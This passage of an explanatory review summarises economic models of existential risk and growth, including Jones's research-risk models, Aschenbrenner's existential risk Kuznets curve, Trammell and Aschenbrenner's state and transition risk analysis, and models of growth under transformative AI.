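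| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 |

A very large value requires a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards. The last row would require man-made risk to disappear almost completely, because the upper bound on natural extinction risk given earlier, one in 870,000 a year, is about 0.01% a century.

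A short time of perils also weakens Thorstad's claim that pessimism hurts the case for prevention. The value of a given proportional cut in risk varies with r × (1 − r)^(N−1), where r is the risk per century and N is the number of centuries the danger lasts. This factor is largest when r is 1/N. If the danger lasts two centuries, a higher risk makes the cut more valuable until the risk reaches about 50% a century. If it lasts ten centuries, the value peaks at a risk of about 10% a century.

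Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser and so reduce the risk, but Thorstad found little in their accounts to explain a drop of the size required. Greater international unity, for example, would lead governments to count the lives of foreigners. But China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so unity would make reducing risk less than seven times as important to them. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but much less against engineered pathogens or hostile AI, which Ord considers far more dangerous. Thorstad set aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the danger. Of the arguments Thorstad did examine, one of the best was the economic argument that people may choose to buy more safety as they get richer.

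### When a new idea might kill everyone

The economic argument grew out of work by Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, a paper published in its final form in 2016. Jones began with a "Russian roulette" model. Each generation lives for one period and decides whether to do research. With probability 1 − π, research raises its consumption by a proportion g. With probability π, research kills it. When g is small, research is worthwhile if

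g > π/(1 − π) × v(c)

As before, v(c) is the value of a period of life as a multiple of consumption. This value rises with income if γ is 1 or more, so a richer generation needs a larger gain to justify the same risk. The table shows the highest risk of death a generation would accept for a 50% rise in consumption, based on the exact condition, (1 − π) × u(1.5c) > u(c), with v set at six today.

| γ | At today's consumption | Ten times richer | A hundred times richer |
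|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.0% | 12% | 16% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If γ is below 1, people become more willing to gamble as they get richer, and research never stops. If γ is 1 or more, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, so research eventually stops and growth ends. An early draft of *Life and Growth* (Jones 2010) uses a slightly different model, in which the disaster kills everyone rather than a fraction of the population. In that model, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually if γ is below 1. If γ is 1 or more, society stops research unless a catastrophe happens first.

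Research can take a long time to stop, though. If π is 1% and γ is 2, it stops after four generations, when people are about five times richer than today, and humanity has a 96% chance of surviving until then. If γ is 1, it stops after 85 generations, when people are hundreds of trillions of times richer, and the chance of surviving that long is 43%. Each generation in the model considers only its own welfare, so it ignores both the descendants it might prevent from existing and the benefits its discoveries would bring them.

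### Research that saves lives

Research can also make life safer, so Jones built a second model with two kinds of ideas. Some make consumption goods cheaper to produce, and others do the same for life-saving goods such as medicines, airbags and pollution scrubbers. Society decides how to divide its workers and scientists between the two.

Let ℓ be the share of workers who make consumption goods, m a person's yearly risk of death, and V the value of a life as a multiple of yearly consumption. The best division satisfies

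(1 − ℓ)/ℓ = β × m × V

The exponent β measures how well safety spending works, so 1% more life-saving goods per person reduces mortality by β per cent. As the economy grows, mortality, m, falls, which leaves fewer deaths to prevent. But if γ is above 1, the value of life, V, rises by roughly γ − 1 per cent for each 1% of consumption growth. If γ − 1 is greater than β, the value of life rises faster than mortality falls, and society moves almost all its workers and scientists into saving lives. If γ − 1 is smaller than β, they move the other way.

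In the first case, consumption keeps growing, but more slowly than it could. Jones found that, across a range of plausible parameters, consumption would grow in the long run at between 33% and 79% of the feasible rate. Total output grows as fast as before, because faster growth in life-saving goods makes up the difference. Unlike in the roulette model, growth doesn't have to stop, because mortality depends on how many life-saving goods people have, not on whether anyone is making discoveries.

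Jones estimated β from American data. Between 1960 and 2007, mortality fell by 1.2% a year while real health spending rose by 4.1%, which gives a β of 0.29 if spending caused the whole decline. A more careful study by Hall and Jones found 0.10 to 0.25. Society should therefore shift towards safety if γ is above roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Freeman and Groom recommended a γ of 1.25 for British policy, which falls inside that range, while many modellers use 1.5, which is above it.

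Health's share of American research and development rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007, which is the direction a high γ predicts. Jones also cited two studies that found the value of life rising about twice as fast as income over time. The meta-analysis mentioned earlier found it rising more slowly than income, but studies over time are more relevant to a whole society getting richer. Still, the growth of health spending is weak evidence that rich societies will buy protection against extinction. People who buy medicine or a safer car get most of the benefit themselves, whereas protection against extinction benefits everybody, including those who don't pay.

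### Aschenbrenner's three possible futures

Aschenbrenner adapted the two-sector model to existential risk in a 2019 draft, which became a Global Priorities Institute working paper in 2020. Consumption output C and safety output H each depend on the number of workers in the sector, L, and the technology they use:

C = A^α × L_C and H = B^α × L_H

Scientists improve either the consumption technology A or the safety technology B. Growth is semi-endogenous, so sustaining it requires more scientists over time, and population growth supplies them. A planner chooses how many people do research and how to divide both scientists and workers between the consumption and safety sectors.

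The main change from Jones's model is in the hazard:

δ = constant × C^ε × H^(−β)

A 1% rise in consumption output raises the hazard by ε per cent, and a 1% rise in safety output lowers it by β per cent. Here β concerns humanity's survival rather than individual mortality. The equation uses total output instead of output per person because the risk of an escaped virus or a nuclear war depends on the number of laboratories or weapons, not the number per person.

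If consumption and safety output grow at the same rate, the hazard rises when ε is greater than β. With Aschenbrenner's illustrative values of 0.4 for ε and 0.3 for β, a tenfold increase in both raises the hazard by 26%. Each doubling of consumption requires about 2.5 times as much safety output to keep the hazard constant.

Whether society can keep up also depends on how productive research is. Let R = αλ/(1 − φ) be the long-run growth in output per person that each 1% of population growth makes possible, where λ measures how much extra scientists add to the flow of ideas and φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. There are three main cases.

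| Condition | Fixed share of people working on safety | Planner's choice if γ is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ε < β | Hazard falls towards zero | Hazard falls towards zero |
| ε > β and (ε − β)/β < R | Hazard rises without limit | Hazard rises, then falls towards zero |
| (ε − β)/β > R | Hazard rises without limit | Catastrophe is certain |

In the middle case, people at first have much to gain from consumption and spend little on safety. As they get richer, they value life more and move workers, then scientists, into safety, until safety output grows fast enough to reduce the hazard. Aschenbrenner called this pattern the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, a similar pattern in pollution. It offers an economic explanation for a time of perils, when humanity has become rich enough to endanger itself but cannot yet pay for protection.

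The planner doesn't need to care much about distant generations for this to happen. If γ is 2, doubling consumption increases the demand for safety about as much as cutting pure time preference from 2% to 1%. But γ must be above 1. Otherwise the planner still moves people into safety work, but too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

The third case is hopeless because population growth raises the hazard faster than safety research can lower it. Stopping population growth wouldn't help for long, because it would also end progress in safety technology and leave the hazard constant.

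### How the numbers produce a warning about stagnation

Aschenbrenner had no direct measurements of ε or β, but argued from history that ε is larger. Output and man-made risk both seem to have grown greatly over the past century, while the share of output spent on safety doesn't seem to have fallen. If the hazard equation is correct, this can happen only if ε exceeds β. But Aschenbrenner found no good data on safety spending, and nobody has measured the hazard. The invention of nuclear weapons could also explain much of the increase in risk without any general link between risk and the size of the economy.

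The boundary between survival and doom is also uncertain. Aschenbrenner cites a plausible range of 0.5 to 2 for R. If R is 0.5 and β is 0.3, raising ε from 0.4 to 0.5 moves civilisation from the middle case to the hopeless one. If R is 1.8, as in the simulation, ε would have to exceed 0.84 to do so. Aschenbrenner admits that the hopeless case is "surprisingly possible", but concentrates on the middle one partly because nothing anyone does can change the outcome in the hopeless case.

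The simulation sets γ at 1.5, pure time preference at 2% and population growth at 1%. Aschenbrenner chose most of the remaining parameters so that the model's present day has consumption growth of about 1% a year, 95% of workers making consumption goods, a life-year worth four times annual consumption and a hazard of about 0.1%. He offered the simulation as an illustration, not a formal calibration.

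On this path, humanity has a 19.3% chance of never suffering a man-made catastrophe. The chance is this low mainly because safety improves slowly. The formulas imply that the hazard eventually falls by only 0.24% a year, so it takes about 280 years to halve. A time of perils this long greatly reduces the value of making one century safer, though the future beyond it is very valuable because the hazard keeps falling.

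Aschenbrenner then doubled population growth to 2% for 30 years. The hazard was higher at first, but people became richer sooner and shifted toward safety earlier, which raised the long-run chance of survival to 20.8%. A temporary boom, with 40 years of 2% population growth followed by 40 years of none, left the eventual population unchanged but lowered the chance of survival by about 0.17 percentage points. These differences are small, and Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the separately fitted simulations behind them matched imperfectly.

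The same reasoning led Aschenbrenner to fear stagnation. If growth stops permanently while the hazard is 0.1% a year, society never becomes rich enough to remove the danger, and catastrophe is eventually certain. A 30-year pause that only delays the rest of the path adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard and lowers the chance of survival from 19.3% to 18.7%.

This is the opposite of the Russian roulette model, in which stopping research eliminates the danger. The models differ on whether the risk comes mainly from things that already exist or from new discoveries. A reader raised this problem in the discussion under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the forum post that announced Aschenbrenner's draft. Trammell agreed that experiments can add to the risk and that the model leaves this out, but guessed that existing weapons and climate instability accounted for most of the current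 hazard. By that guess, if the hazard were 1% a century, halting growth might lower it only to 0.8%. Much of Ord's one-in-six estimate, by contrast, comes from technologies that don't exist yet.

The reader also pointed out that the benefits of faster growth take centuries to arrive. Over the first hundred years, the accelerated path is more dangerous. If advanced AI settles humanity's fate within that time, the later gains in safety may never matter. The delay also makes the model hard to test. Aschenbrenner noted that even someone looking at the data hundreds of years after the acceleration would conclude that growth had increased the risk.

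### Rivalry and the single planner

The planner in this model chooses for the whole world. Carl Shulman, who researches existential risk, objected that this meant "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A world that made such decisions collectively would have no nuclear arsenals, because it would spend nothing on using them. Real governments build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals, and AI developers may take risks for similar reasons. Shulman argued that this fear can persist however rich people become.

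One problem is that each country pays for safety but receives only a fraction of the benefit. A country with 5% of the world's people that counts only its own citizens' lives values protection at a twentieth of what the planner would. It would devote the same share of its workers to safety as the planner would today only if v were 20 times higher. Starting from a v of six, people would have to become about 17 times richer if γ is 2, or more than 230 times richer if γ is 1.5. At 2% annual growth, that would take roughly 140 or 270 years, respectively.

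Growth could therefore overcome selfishness, but slowly. Whether it could overcome rivalry is less clear. Conquest also kills people, so a richer country that values its citizens' lives more highly may spend more on weapons as well as on safety. Aschenbrenner accepted that the planner's choice was not a forecast, but defended it as the goal that future institutions would probably aim for. The Kuznets curve is thus a reason to think that a well-governed world could become safe, but much weaker evidence that the actual world will.

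Thorstad made a similar complaint about the planner and added two about the source of the danger. Most people who consider existential risk high worry about AI and engineered pathogens, and these dangers depend more on what people know how to do than on how much they consume. One reply in the forum discussion was that ideas do no harm until somebody uses them, so the amount of production matters. That argument is more convincing for factories and laboratories than for a pathogen that a single group could release.

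Thorstad also complained that safety research can create dangers of its own. A system for deflecting asteroids could also direct one towards Earth, and Ord thinks that developing such a system might increase the overall risk. In Aschenbrenner's equation, however, more safety output always lowers the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner later replaced this model with one in which technology itself is a source of the hazard, which addresses Thorstad's first complaint, but they kept the single planner.

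## Working out whether faster technology raises or lowers total risk

In the model that replaced Aschenbrenner's, Trammell and Aschenbrenner left out the scientists and workers and asked what would happen if technology moved faster along its current path. The answer depends on the type of risk. State risk is the danger from having a technology at all, such as the chance in any year that somebody launches a nuclear arsenal. Transition risk is the danger from developing a technology, such as the one-time chance that a virology experiment goes wrong. Faster progress shortens exposure to state risk, but it may leave transition risk unchanged or increase it.

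Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion has become more qualified over time. In the abstract of the first 2024 version of their paper, they wrote that acceleration "typically decreases the risk that such a catastrophe ever occurs". In a later abstract, they limited this claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which every technology speeds up together. In the December 2025 revision, they look for the growth rate that minimises risk and find that it is "typically positive and may easily be high".

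### Adding up risk by technology level

Suppose first that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A, and that nobody makes policy. It is easier to see the effect of speed by adding up cumulative risk over technology levels instead of dates. Let Ȧ be the amount by which A rises each year. Crossing a small step dA then takes dA/Ȧ years, so cumulative risk is

X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Total risk depends on how dangerous each level of technology is and how long the world spends there. Speeding up changes only the time spent at each level. Suppose, for example, that technology has to pass through three stages before the hazard becomes negligible.

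| Stage | Yearly hazard | Risk added at normal speed (50 years each) | Risk added at double speed (25 years each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Total | | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Doubling the speed raises the chance of survival from 78% to 88%, but for a long time it looks like a mistake. After 50 years, the fast world has a 9.5% chance of having ended, compared with 4.9% for the slow world, because the fast world reached the dangerous second stage sooner. The two chances are equal at year 75, and after that the fast world is more likely to have survived.

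Stopping in the first stage makes an eventual catastrophe certain, because the risk keeps accumulating. But a permanent hazard of 0.1% a year takes 250 years to add up to 0.25, so anyone who cares only about the next two centuries should still prefer to stop there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the long-run problem by imagining a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard may well have been lower then, but humanity would have to relive the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs, and with enough repetitions one of them would end in catastrophe.

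If technology never becomes safe enough, cumulative risk is infinite. A temporary acceleration then cannot change the final outcome, but a permanent one sometimes can. For example, suppose the hazard rate is 1/A, where A is the level of technology. If A grows in proportion to time, the hazard falls like 1/t, too slowly for survival to be possible. Survival becomes possible if growth speeds up so that A rises with the square of time, because the hazard then falls like 1/t².

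A jump in technology lowers total risk only if progress then continues. If technology were about to barely advance for a century, a jump today would leave people at a more dangerous level of technology for all that time, and might raise total risk.

### When a planner can buy safety

This shows only that faster progress helps if it eventually leads to safety. It gives no reason to think that progress will do so, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that accelerating on this basis would rest on "blind hope". They therefore add to their model a planner who can give up consumption for safety.

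Technology A now sets the most that people could consume, and it grows at a constant rate g. The planner chooses x, the fraction of this potential that people actually consume, so C = A × x. A lower x could mean a ban on a risky product or spending on pandemic detection. The hazard is

δ = constant × A^α × x^β

Here α and β have new meanings. A 1% advance in technology raises the hazard by α%, and a 1% cut in x lowers it by β%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than both α and 1. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard if people use all of it. If people instead keep their consumption at the old level, x halves, which divides the doubled hazard by four and leaves it at half its original level.

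The argument depends heavily on the assumption that β is larger than α. If it were not, holding consumption constant would not reduce the hazard, and humanity could survive only by letting consumption fall to zero. Growth would then make no difference to the outcome, much as in the hopeless case of the 2020 model.

To decide how much to sacrifice, the planner compares the cost and benefit of giving up another 1% of consumption. The cost in utility is 1% of C^(1−γ). The benefit is a β per cent cut in the hazard, multiplied by W, the expected discounted value of everything still to come. Once sacrifices are under way, the two must be equal:

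C^(1−γ) = β × δ × W

At first the left side is larger, so x stays at 1 and the hazard rises by αg a year. As people get richer, consumption becomes less valuable at the margin (if γ is above 1), while the hazard and the value of the future both rise. Sacrifice begins when the two sides are equal.

Rearranging the condition gives the hazard from then on, δ = C^(1−γ)/(βW), so survival depends on γ. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling and so does W, while C^(1−γ) keeps shrinking as consumption grows, so the hazard falls exponentially. If γ is exactly 1, C^(1−γ) stays at 1 while W rises linearly, so the hazard falls only like 1/t and catastrophe is eventually certain. If γ is below 1, W grows as fast as C^(1−γ), and the hazard settles at a constant level. With γ at 0.5 and the simulation's other values, that level is 0.5% a year, which gives an expected future of 200 years. Stopping growth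 today, with the hazard at 0.1% a year, would give 1,000 years, so in this case growth would shorten civilisation's expected life.

Even with γ above 1, the hazard can fall slowly. With the simulation's other values unchanged, the hazard eventually halves every 104 years if γ is 2, every 173 years if γ is 1.5, and every 312 years if γ is 1.25, which is Freeman and Groom's value for γ.

Survival also requires technology to keep growing fast enough. If technology grew as a power of time, t^k, instead of exponentially, k would have to exceed (β + γ − 1)/((β − α)(γ − 1)), which is 5 in the simulation. Linear growth (k = 1) would make catastrophe certain.

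Trammell and Aschenbrenner also tried other hazard functions. In one, safety comes from redundant safeguards that fail independently. The hazard then falls by g(γ − 1) a year in the long run, or 1% with these values, so it halves every 69 years. The Kuznets curve therefore appears under more than one hazard function, but only if safety spending can outpace the danger.

### The simulated path and a ten-year leap

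The simulation sets γ at 1.5 and both growth and the planner's discount rate at 2%. Year 0 stands for 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so year 75 is roughly the present. By then a year of life is worth four times yearly consumption and the hazard is about 0.1%.

Sacrifice begins around year 100, some 25 years from now, when the hazard peaks at about 0.18%. Humanity's chance of avoiding a man-made existential catastrophe from year 75 onwards is about 65%, compared with 19% in the 2020 simulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α, β and the constant partly to make the curve easy to read, so neither the date of the peak nor the 65% is a forecast.

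The planner's condition explains why nobody gives up consumption to reduce risk yet. If each future year is worth about four years of consumption, and discounting makes the whole future count as about 50 years, the future is worth roughly 200 years of consumption. Giving up 1% of consumption would cut the hazard by 2%, or about 0.002 percentage points. That reduction is worth about 0.45% of a year's consumption, less than half of the 1% given up.

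Real governments do spend something on safety. Another version of the model accounts for this by assuming that the first safety measures are so effective that some sacrifice is worthwhile from the start, and the hazard still rises and then falls.

People eventually sacrifice most of their potential consumption. In the long run, the fraction they consume falls by 1.2% a year, or about 70% a century, though actual consumption still rises by 0.8% a year. Under some other hazard functions, the best policy stops consumption growth while technology continues to advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore insist that their result is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies. In their model, one of the main benefits of faster progress is that it "hastens the day when regulation is severe".

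Now suppose technology jumps ahead by ten years today, an increase of 22%. The world skips the hazard it would have faced in those ten years:

0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt = 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) = 0.011

A ten-year leap multiplies the chance of survival by e^0.011, or about 1.011, which raises it from 65% to about 65.7%. Cumulative risk on this path is about 0.43, so cutting the hazard by 2.6% at every date would have the same effect. That looks easier than the leap, since Ord suggests in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that advancing progress by just one year might take as much effort as everyone alive puts in over a year.

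With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's parameters, greater patience reduces long-run risk considerably more than better technology does. Halving the discount rate lowers the hazard in the distant future by 43%, while doubling the level of technology lowers it by 13%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the two effects as comparable, but they would be equal only if γ were 3.

A leap also makes humanity lose the years it skips, which the survival figures leave out. If an outside event such as the death of the sun sets the end date, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final quality. If humanity's own technology causes the end, the advance also brings the end forward, so the net effect is to lose a year at today's quality. In that case, according to Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, the loss always outweighs the benefit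 of reaching better years sooner.

Ord adds that the answer could change if the leap also skips the risk of that year, as it does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If the risk is 0.1% a year, a one-year leap avoids a 0.1% chance of losing the future but gives up one year at today's level. For someone with no pure time preference, the leap is worthwhile if the future is worth more than 1,000 such years. So the case for speed as a way of helping the far future depends on both a real danger now and a long future after it.

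### When discovery itself is the danger

*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, illustrates the argument with the example that ten steps towards safe AI are less dangerous if they take five years instead of 20. This is correct for state risk. If each year carries a 0.5% risk, the total chance of catastrophe is 9.5% over 20 years and 2.5% over five. But if the danger comes from the steps themselves, and each has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe whenever it happens, the total is 9.6% at either speed.

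To cover both kinds of danger, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of development as well as its level:

δ = constant × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how much riskier each year becomes when more discoveries happen at once. Doubling the speed of progress multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time spent on any stretch of progress, so it multiplies the risk of that stretch by 2^(ζ−1). Faster progress therefore lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. If ζ is exactly 1, as in Jones's Russian roulette model, speed doesn't change total risk.

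An exponent above 1 is easy to imagine, because a regulator who can inspect only one dangerous research programme a year may miss something if five begin together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't estimate ζ, and it's hard to see what data anyone could use to do so.

Policy changes these thresholds. When development speeds up, the planner responds to the higher hazard by giving up more consumption, which offsets part of the extra danger. Once the planner has started giving up consumption, a brief acceleration lowers risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), a threshold of 5 in the simulation. The table shows how doubling the speed changes the risk of a short stretch of progress.

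| ζ | Safety policy fixed | Planner already making sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50% | −50% |
| 0.5 | −29% | −46% |
| 1 | no change | −43% |
| 1.5 | +41% | −38% |
| 2 | +100% | −34% |

The right-hand column is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that one safety measure can cover any number of experiments at once. That is reasonable for wastewater monitoring, which can detect an escaped virus from any laboratory, but not for protective equipment, which every laboratory needs for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates this effect, and they call the transition-risk model "in no sense a thorough study".

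The higher threshold applies only after the planner starts making sacrifices, which in the simulation is 25 years away. Until then, a small acceleration raises transition risk whenever ζ is above 1, just as it would without any policy.

If all risk comes from new discoveries, stopping technological progress for good is the safest path, as in the roulette model. But slowing progress may be no safer if the same discoveries are eventually made, and it is more dangerous if ζ is below 1.

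### The growth rate with the least risk

The real world has both kinds of risk, and the 2025 revision covers them together. Its central result, quoted in the business newsletter article *Strategy* (2PM, 2026), is that the growth rate that minimises risk may be finite if simultaneous experiments are disproportionately dangerous, but it remains positive "as long as there is any state risk at all".

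As a simplified example of how the two effects balance, suppose that ζ is 2, policy is fixed, and humanity must cross every technology level before it reaches safety. At today's 2% growth, the total hazard is 0.1% a year. The table gives the cumulative risk of a stretch of progress that takes a century at 2% growth, depending on how much of today's hazard comes from existing technology.

| Growth rate | 80% from existing technology | 20% from existing technology |
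|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4% | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 8% | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The safest growth rate is 4%, twice today's, in the first case and 1% in the second. Both are positive, as the general result requires, but the first implies that the world should speed up and the second that it should slow down. The safest rate also depends on the exponent ζ. If 80% of the hazard comes from existing technology, the safest rate is 8% when ζ is 1.5 and 2.5% when ζ is 3.

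Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that when technology is developing more slowly than the safest rate, speeding it up raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk. A government would need to know whether it was above or below that rate, which the mathematics cannot settle. Trammell's earlier guess that existing dangers make up about 80% of the hazard favours faster growth. People who worry mainly about a few risky steps in developing AI would put the share much lower. Ord's estimates don't settle the matter either, because a technology that doesn't exist yet could pose state risk once it is developed.

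### Speeding up only part of technology

The results so far require everything that affects the hazard to speed up together, except policy that responds to the new path. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which part of the path depends only on calendar time. The hazard is A × x, and x now falls as 1/(1 + t)². The fall in x might represent institutions and safety tools that improve with time regardless of the rest of technology.

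In this example, time t is measured in centuries and the hazard is scaled to start at 0.1% a year. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard falls in proportion to (1 + t)^(−1.5), which adds up to a finite total. If technology accelerates to (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard falls in proportion to (1 + t)^(−0.5), which is so slow that cumulative risk is infinite.

| | Slower technology | Faster technology |
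|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 87% | 63% |
| Chance of surviving 10,000 years | 84% | 16% |
| Chance of surviving forever | 82% | 0% |

Both worlds get safer every year, so people in the faster one could easily think that they were on the right track.

Choosing which technologies to speed up can matter more than overall speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They also say that subsidising a risky technology that nobody would otherwise have developed is not acceleration as they define it, and may raise the risk.

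Faster, please! goes wrong here in concluding that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". A boom in AI is a sector-neutral acceleration only if defences against AI, and the institutions that oversee it, speed up as much as the AI systems themselves. AI that sped up all research would come closer to this, but laws and treaties would still take time to negotiate. The theorem doesn't cover a pause in AI alone either, because other technology would keep advancing.

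Faster progress can also make a danger start sooner without making it end sooner. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), speeding up science by a year adds a year to the dangerous period. A programme that did this would lower the overall risk of extinction only if it also made each year about 2% less risky. The paper considers a better-designed programme that would cut the yearly risk by about 0.26%, roughly an eighth of the reduction needed.

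### Slow governments and competing developers

On the simulated path, a one-year halt to progress across the whole economy adds about 0.001 to cumulative risk and lowers the chance of survival by 0.07 percentage points. The halt would still reduce total risk if the extra year allowed regulators to remove more than 0.25% of all the risk still to come.

A comment under the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises the possibility that the world is at the foot of a very high peak in risk, perhaps because of advanced AI. If the second stage in the three-stage example carried a hazard of 3% a year instead of 0.3%, going through it at normal speed would leave a 20% chance of survival, and stopping beforehand would be safer for 1,600 years. A 100-year pause before the peak would add only 0.1 to cumulative risk, so it would be worthwhile if it let people make the second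 stage at least 7% less dangerous. The comment also suggests a third option, spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth.

Present policy seems far from the best. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over a decade could lower the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. Cutting risk by 5% for 0.06% of world consumption implies a β of about 87 for the first safety measures, compared with 2 in the simulation. If the estimate is even roughly right, the first sacrifices would be worth nearly 20 times their cost at the simulation's present hazard, so there is no reason to wait 25 years.

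Underspending on safety doesn't by itself make faster technological progress riskier overall. If the simulated world is divided into 20 equal countries, each of which considers only its own citizens, they start making sacrifices for safety after roughly 130 years instead of 25. By then the hazard is around 1.5% a year, and the long-run chance of survival is only a few per cent, compared with 65% in the undivided world. Yet these countries still become more careful as they get richer, and moving faster still shortens their time at each dangerous level. Slowing down helps when safety depends on something that growth doesn't bring forward, such as negotiating a treaty, or when moving faster makes people less careful.

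Shulman's objection about rivalry applies to this model as well as to the 2020 one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the planner with firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner in expectation. The effect on danger changes sign at a cutoff, so extra resources can make the race either safer or more dangerous. Merging firms, regulating their resources or letting a cautious public developer enter the race can improve welfare, depending on how many firms are competing and what resources they have. A model with one planner cannot represent either of these factors.

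## Projecting economic growth under transformative AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model shows how faster technological progress would affect risk, but it doesn't explain what would speed progress up. AI is the obvious candidate. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the models that economists use to study AI's effect on growth. It began as a Global Priorities Institute working paper in 2020 and appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

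These models start from two long-standing patterns. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, and workers have received roughly 60% of national income. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation between Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, one of the speakers calls it "incredibly surprising" that the labour share stayed so high through the automation since the Industrial Revolution. Transformative AI would, by definition, end at least one of these patterns.

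### Machines that make more machines

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily machines can replace workers. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of using machines, firms use σ per cent more machines per worker. When σ is below 1, there are soon too few people to operate extra machines, and capital's share of income falls as machines accumulate. When σ is above 1, capital's share rises. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States.

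AI and robots that could do any job would push σ above 1. In the extreme case, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, and output is

Y = A × K + B × L

Suppose yearly output is AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and each machine produces A a year and each worker B. Society can turn each unit of output into one new machine, so A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose A is 0.5, people reinvest 40% of output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. Once machines produce nearly everything, the economy grows by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 15% a year, without any new technology. If technology also keeps raising A, the growth rate keeps rising.

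The labour share falls towards zero even if nobody's pay falls. If machines' output grows by 10% a year while workers' output stays the same, the labour share drops from 60% to 8% in 30 years and to 1.3% in 50.

Ordinary growth raises wages, so if machines can do all human work at some fixed cost, hiring people will eventually cost more than building the machines, even if the machines never become cheap. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect a period of rapid growth and a collapsing labour share at some point, though not necessarily soon.

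### What partial automation does to growth

AI might take over most jobs without taking all of them. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides, begins with a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira in which machines do some tasks and people do the rest:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

A is now the general level of technology, and α is both the fraction of tasks that machines do and capital's share of income. Better technology raises output directly. It also lets people invest more, which raises output again. In the long run capital per person grows as fast as output per person, so g = g_A + αg, where g_A is the growth rate of technology. Rearranging gives

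g = g_A/(1 − α)

The table applies this formula with technology improving by 1.33% a year and constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both machines and workers doubles output.

| Capital's share of income | Long-run growth per person |
|---|---|
| One-third | 2.0% |
| One-half | 2.7% |
| Two-thirds | 4.0% |
| Nine-tenths | 13.3% |
| 95% | 26.7% |

These are long-run rates rather than near-term forecasts, because capital takes time to build up. Suppose capital's share jumps overnight from one-third to nine-tenths without changing output that day. With a constant population, 20% of output invested and 5% of capital wearing out each year, growth starts at 3.1% and rises to 4.6% after 20 years, 6.9% after 50 and 9.9% after a century. Reaching 13% sooner would take more saving, cheaper machines or faster technological progress.

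Zeira's model also fits the past badly. It implies that twentieth-century automation should have raised both growth and capital's share, but neither changed much for most of the century. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones offered an explanation in 2019. In their model, people need every task, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, automating some tasks makes the remaining human tasks scarcer and more valuable.

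Suppose machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year. The same number of workers then concentrate on fewer tasks, and their effective labour grows by θ/(1 − σ) a year, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5 and θ is 1%, growth is 2% a year and can continue with a stable labour share even as machines approach 100% of tasks. In this model, AI raises growth only if it speeds up automation. Doubling θ to 2%, for example, would raise growth to 4%.

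### Automating research

AI could also speed up technology itself. The usual equation for producing ideas is

g_A = constant × E^λ × A^(φ−1)

E is research effort. As in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, λ reflects the effect of extra effort and φ the effect of past discoveries. A permanent 1% increase in effort eventually raises technology by λ/(1 − φ) per cent, which is the long-run return to research.

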